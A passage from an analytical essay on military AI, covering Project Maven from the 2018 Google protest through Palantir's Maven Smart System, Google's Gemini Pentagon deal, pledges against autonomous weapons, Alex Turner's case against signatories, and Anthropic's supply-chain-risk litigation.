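Money probably explains much of the difference between the two companies' responses. Even $15 million was trivial for Google, which could give up Maven and still seek the Pentagon's much larger cloud contracts. Liu said Clarifai's contract was worth $7 million for six months, and people familiar with it told Bloomberg it was far bigger than any of the company's commercial deals. Zeiler saw it as a tryout for more defence work. He later set up a subsidiary in Washington for government contracts, and its head, Sean Alger, said his own chances would improve if Google left the market.

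Clarifai also had only about a hundred employees, so even a petition signed by all of them could not have made news the way Google's did. Google's employees could point to a single contract with an end date, and Pichai could let it lapse without granting their wider demand. O'Sullivan, by contrast, wanted Zeiler to rule out a line of business he was trying to enter.

Metz reported that, like Clarifai, as many as 20 other companies had worked on Maven without withdrawing over ethical concerns. He also reported that the Clarifai employees who signed the letter doubted that regulation was the answer and thought the immediate responsibility lay with the company. By August 2019 O'Sullivan had come to disagree. She told Maldonado that executives have more power than workers and that legislation is the best way to bring about change.

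### Maven after Google

The protest ended Google's contract, but the military went on using Google's work. The company's algorithms supported Maven in Afghanistan until the contract finished in 2019. Another company then maintained them until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work, according to Kraus's summary of Manson's book. Google's withdrawal therefore took about two years to have its full effect. The protesters' demand that Google never build warfare technology went further than anything the company agreed to.

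The main character of Manson's book is Cukor, who agreed to talk to her only after almost a year of persuasion, according to the excerpt *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026). Her account of Maven's start is less flattering than early reports. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described "frankly incredible success" and strong praise from users in the fight against ISIS, but Manson found that special operators in Somalia thought the first software useless and disconnected it. The software improved, and during one raid it detected someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. By the end of 2018, more than 60 sites were using Maven.

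Palantir, a data company with long experience of military work, built the Maven Smart System and became the main contractor. The war in Ukraine contributed a good deal to its success. By May 2022 an American army corps was using the system to find Russian targets and pass their approximate positions to Ukrainian forces. The corps passed on 70 targets on some days and 267 on its busiest. In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five of the military's combatant commands, according to Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*. A year later, the ceiling on its Maven contract passed $1 billion.

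Growth has been faster still in 2026. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said the system had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The war with Iran accounts for much of the increase. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. In March the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that the system become a "program of record", with a lasting place in the budget.

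These figures are good evidence that Maven makes targeting faster. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using it matched the performance of a unit that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up decisions without losing rigour or judgement. A count of targets cannot support that conclusion, because it includes wrong targets too.

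### Employee leverage in 2018 and 2026

In April 2026 news leaked that Google was about to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal, and by early May it had about 1,000 signatures, according to Beatrice Nolan's Fortune article *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). That would be little more than 1 per cent of Google's staff even if the company had not grown since 2018. Google went ahead with the deal and told employees in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military.

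Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Maven, gave Fortune several reasons why staff are in a weaker position. Layoffs and cost-cutting have made people more afraid for their jobs, and companies want to move money into AI that they think may replace engineers. She said technology workers had never organised well because their employers had usually treated them well. Google also learned from Maven and closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network, the kind of channels through which news of the contract had spread in 2018.

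A researcher at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini, supported her last point, saying that many colleagues did not know about the deal because Google had never clearly told them it was negotiating or had signed one. The number of signatures may therefore understate the opposition. Google had also kept quiet about Maven, but in 2018 employees could find one another once they heard of it.

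The technology has also made refusal harder. The Group of Nine could decline to build one feature that the Pentagon wanted, but Gemini is a general-purpose model, and the people who improve it for ordinary customers also improve it for the military. Someone at DeepMind who objects to the military use has no separate work to turn down and can only refuse by leaving.

Google would have broken with OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia by refusing, since all of them had accepted similar terms. Anthropic had held out, and the Pentagon then labelled it a supply-chain risk. Outside pressure could still have some effect. When OpenAI signed an agreement, customers boycotted ChatGPT, employees objected and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Google's agreement attracted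 much less attention, and the DeepMind researcher hoped only that the remaining leverage might win a commitment to more transparency.

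## Promises not to build autonomous weapons

The employees who opposed the Gemini contract could point to promises Google and its executives had already made. Between 2014 and 2018, DeepMind's founders, several leading researchers and Google promised to keep AI out of some or all military work. None of these promises prevented the contract, partly because of their wording and partly because nobody outside Google could enforce them.

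### What makes a weapon autonomous

A lethal autonomous weapon uses software to select and attack people without a human deciding on each attack. The software Google worked on for Maven only labelled objects in video and left the later decisions to an analyst and an officer. The same neural network could find the target in either case.

Some weapons need a person's approval for every attack but leave hardly any time to think. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" because an operator with too little time may become a rubber stamp, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Even under that rule, one officer could approve a whole day's targets in 28 minutes at the rate of the Iran war, about 340 targets a day. Such a system would not count as autonomous, but it would involve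 very little human judgement.

### DeepMind's condition of sale

In *Genius Makers*, Metz reports only the first of the three promises, the military ban that DeepMind's founders wanted, along with an ethics board, when they sold the company to Google in 2014. The two later promises are public documents, so their wording is better evidence than any book's account.

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, has said the acquisition agreement ruled out any use of DeepMind's technology for "military or intelligence purposes". Alex Turner, a former research scientist at the company, quotes him in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. This was the broadest of the three promises because it covered all military work, not only weapons. It bound Google as the buyer, but only the other parties to the sale could have enforced it, and the founders had become Google employees.

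An independent board might have provided an outside check. Hassabis told his biographer that he had at first wanted a "trustless" arrangement, one that did not depend on anybody's good intentions. He later decided to focus on building trust, so that he would have a say when safety questions came up.

Google DeepMind builds Gemini, which the Pentagon can now use on classified networks. This seems to conflict with the condition Hassabis described. But outsiders have only his description of the agreement, so they can't tell whether Google broke it or the parties later changed it.

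### The 2018 pledge

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, announced a public pledge against lethal autonomous weapons in Stockholm on 18 July 2018. The Future of Life Institute (2018) counted more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals as signatories. DeepMind signed, as did Hassabis individually. The World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018) also lists Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, as an individual signatory. Neither source names Google as a signatory.

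The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) describes lethal autonomous weapons as "selecting and engaging targets without human intervention". Its signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of these weapons. This was much narrower than DeepMind's condition. A signatory could still work on drone video, targeting software or a missile that a soldier aims. Six months later, O'Sullivan asked Clarifai's chief executive for a similar commitment.

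Nobody could enforce the pledge, which set up no committee to hear complaints and had no penalties. The signatories presented it as a stopgap. They called on governments to pass laws and promised to hold themselves to a high standard until then. The institute later counted 30 countries that had endorsed a ban.

A promise like this depends on reputation, which works best when everyone can recognise a breach. The pledge, however, did not define "support". An engineer who writes the code that steers an autonomous drone towards people clearly breaks it, but it is much less clear whether a researcher who improves a general-purpose model supports every weapon a customer might build with it.

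### The weapons clause in Google's AI Principles

In its AI Principles, published in June 2018 after the Maven protest, Google listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or "directly facilitate" injury. This went further than the pledge in one respect, because it covered weapons under full human control as well as autonomous ones.

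But the qualifying words left the promises open to interpretation. Google could have argued that the principal purpose of Maven was to watch video, and that labeling a truck did not "directly" facilitate an injury because an analyst and an officer still had decisions to make. Fortune (2018) complained at the time that it was unclear which weapons "principal purpose" referred to. The surveillance clause had a similar weakness, because it ruled out only surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" and Google did not specify the norms.

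Google also wrote that it would keep working with governments and the military in "many other areas", including cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue. It said that when judging whether a technology might be used harmfully, it would consider whether Google was providing general-purpose tools or developing something custom-made. That distinction has become important because Gemini is a general-purpose tool. Google could have sold the Pentagon access to Gemini without breaking the 2018 clause, if the clause is read leniently. On a stricter reading, the words "or implementation" would have covered a version of Gemini that the military had set up to pick targets.

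Google called the principles "concrete standards", but they bound only Google, which could interpret them as it liked and could also delete them.

### The 2025 revision and the 2026 contract

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the clauses on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. It cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. Hassabis, who co-wrote the announcement, argued that democracies should lead the development of AI. Both are reasons to work with the military, which the old principles already allowed in many areas. They justify dropping the weapons clause only if democracies need Google's help with weapons in particular.

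Hassabis said in a later interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner replies that this can't be true, since Hassabis had announced the changes himself. Turner is right that something important had changed, even on the kindest interpretation, which is that Google had always weighed benefits against risks and was still doing so. A list of things a company will never do is meant to stop it from weighing them case by case.

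The Gemini deal of late April 2026 amended Google's existing Pentagon contract to allow "any lawful government purpose". Such "any lawful use" terms let the government use a model for anything legal, and the company sets no binding limits. However, the contract states that Gemini is not meant for, and "should not be used for", autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without "appropriate human oversight and control".

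Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI explains in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* that under this wording a use would be unwelcome but not a breach of contract. Google also accepted that it had no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".

A binding ban might read: "The government shall not use Gemini to select or attack people unless a named officer approves each attack. Google may inspect the records and may end the service after a breach." This invented clause forbids something specific, lets Google check for breaches and sets a consequence for them. The reported wording does none of this. Changing "should not" to "shall not" would help only a little, because "appropriate" would still be open to interpretation. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, pointed out that appropriate oversight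 need not mean that a person intervenes between the identification of a target and the order to fire. Google would also struggle to detect a breach, since it can't see what people ask Gemini to do on a classified network.

Google agreed to help adjust Gemini's safety settings and filters when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it kept full control of its own. Bullock told Nolan that OpenAI's contract also seemed to offer some guarantee against domestic surveillance. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only some of its contract, less than was known of Google's, and that other parts might undermine the guarantee.

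That leaves the law as the main limit, and it rules out little. Axios reported in April that Congress was far from passing any safeguards on military AI, and the Pentagon has not ruled out fully autonomous weapons. There is also a technical limit for now. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan in May that models like Gemini were too large and slow to run on a drone. He worried more that the contract would set a precedent for later systems and that Google would struggle to tighten the terms afterwards.

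Google still refuses some military work. It had advanced in a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, but withdrew in February 2026. It officially cited a lack of "resourcing", but The Next Web reports that Bloomberg saw records showing the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review.

In practice, Google still seems to apply something like the clause it deleted. It declines to build a weapon but sells a general tool that might become part of one. A review can stop a drone swarm because the reviewers know its purpose in advance, but they don't know how the military will use Gemini.

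### Turner's case against the signatories

Turner had spent months trying to prevent the contract. He wrote a 25-page proposal of contract terms and oversight mechanisms and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. They never got back to him. He persuaded Dean to sign a brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon, and he wanted Dean to threaten to leave if Google signed a deal of its own. He left DeepMind on 9 June 2026.

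Turner argues that Hassabis, Dean and other senior employees promised not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Google now supplies its AI to a military that wants such weapons, and it has signed away its ability to restrict how the AI is used. Continuing to work there therefore appears to break the pledge, and people should keep a pledge even when doing so requires sacrifice. He thinks signatories can honestly explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, explain why they no longer hold it, or quit. Those who stay and say nothing give everyone they deal with reason to trust their next promise less.

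His guess that Dean never threatened to resign is weakly supported. He reasons that a threat would have led to at least some binding limits in the contract. But the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for insisting on limits, and it might have refused them to Google whatever Dean said. Google might then have chosen the contract over Dean.

The usual case for staying is that people who leave give up their influence and are replaced by someone less concerned. Google's withdrawal from the drone contest gives this some support, since it suggests that internal objections can still stop a project, although it is not known whether Hassabis or Dean had any part in it. Turner replies that the Pentagon contract may have been the clearest test Gemini will ever face, and that the influence of the people at the table did not produce one binding provision. He concedes that Hassabis may have prevented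 something worse. Outsiders cannot check this, which makes private influence a poor substitute for the ethics board that DeepMind's founders originally wanted.

Others would say Google is right to supply an elected government, because voters choose the people who direct the armed forces and a few executives should not overrule them through contract terms. This is a strong argument against letting a company switch off a model during an operation. It is a weaker argument against refusing to sell at all, because companies do not have to work for a government just because it was elected. Congress could decide which weapons are acceptable, but until it does, "any lawful use" terms leave most of the decision to Pentagon officials.

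Neither argument addresses the more modest part of Turner's demand. A signatory who stays to influence Google could say so, and one who now believes that democracies need autonomous weapons could openly withdraw from the pledge. Reasonable people can disagree about whether the signatories had to resign, because that depends on what it means to "support" a weapon. But the signatories owed the public an explanation, since they had made the promise in public.

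Dean left Google in August 2026 to found a company. No source links his departure to the contract, so his leaving is not evidence that he came to agree with Turner.

### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic wrote its limits into its contracts. It had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's summary of the court's opinion. The Pentagon needed Anthropic's consent to remove those prohibitions.

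In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that the use of Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

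Anthropic refused only some military work. The Decoder reports that Claude helped Maven select targets during the war with Iran, which DeepMind's 2014 condition would have forbidden. The refusal also did not prevent AI from being available for the uses Anthropic had ruled out, because OpenAI, xAI and Google all accepted the Pentagon's terms. According to Tom's Hardware, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said of Google's deal that avoiding dependence on a single supplier was a priority. Anthropic kept its promise at considerable risk to its business, although Google was still prepared to invest up to $40 billion in the company.

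Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because Hegseth had designated it a supply chain risk under two different laws. In August a federal judge in California found the designation under one of them "illegal and baseless" and called it unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude presented a national security risk.

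The ruling is awkward for any company that wants binding limits, because Hegseth had declared Anthropic a risk five days after it refused to drop its own limits. If the ruling stands, a supplier will be safer with nonbinding language like Google's "should not" than with a ban it can enforce.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond required by Congress, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The September ruling still stood on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on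 three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings favouring the executive branch.
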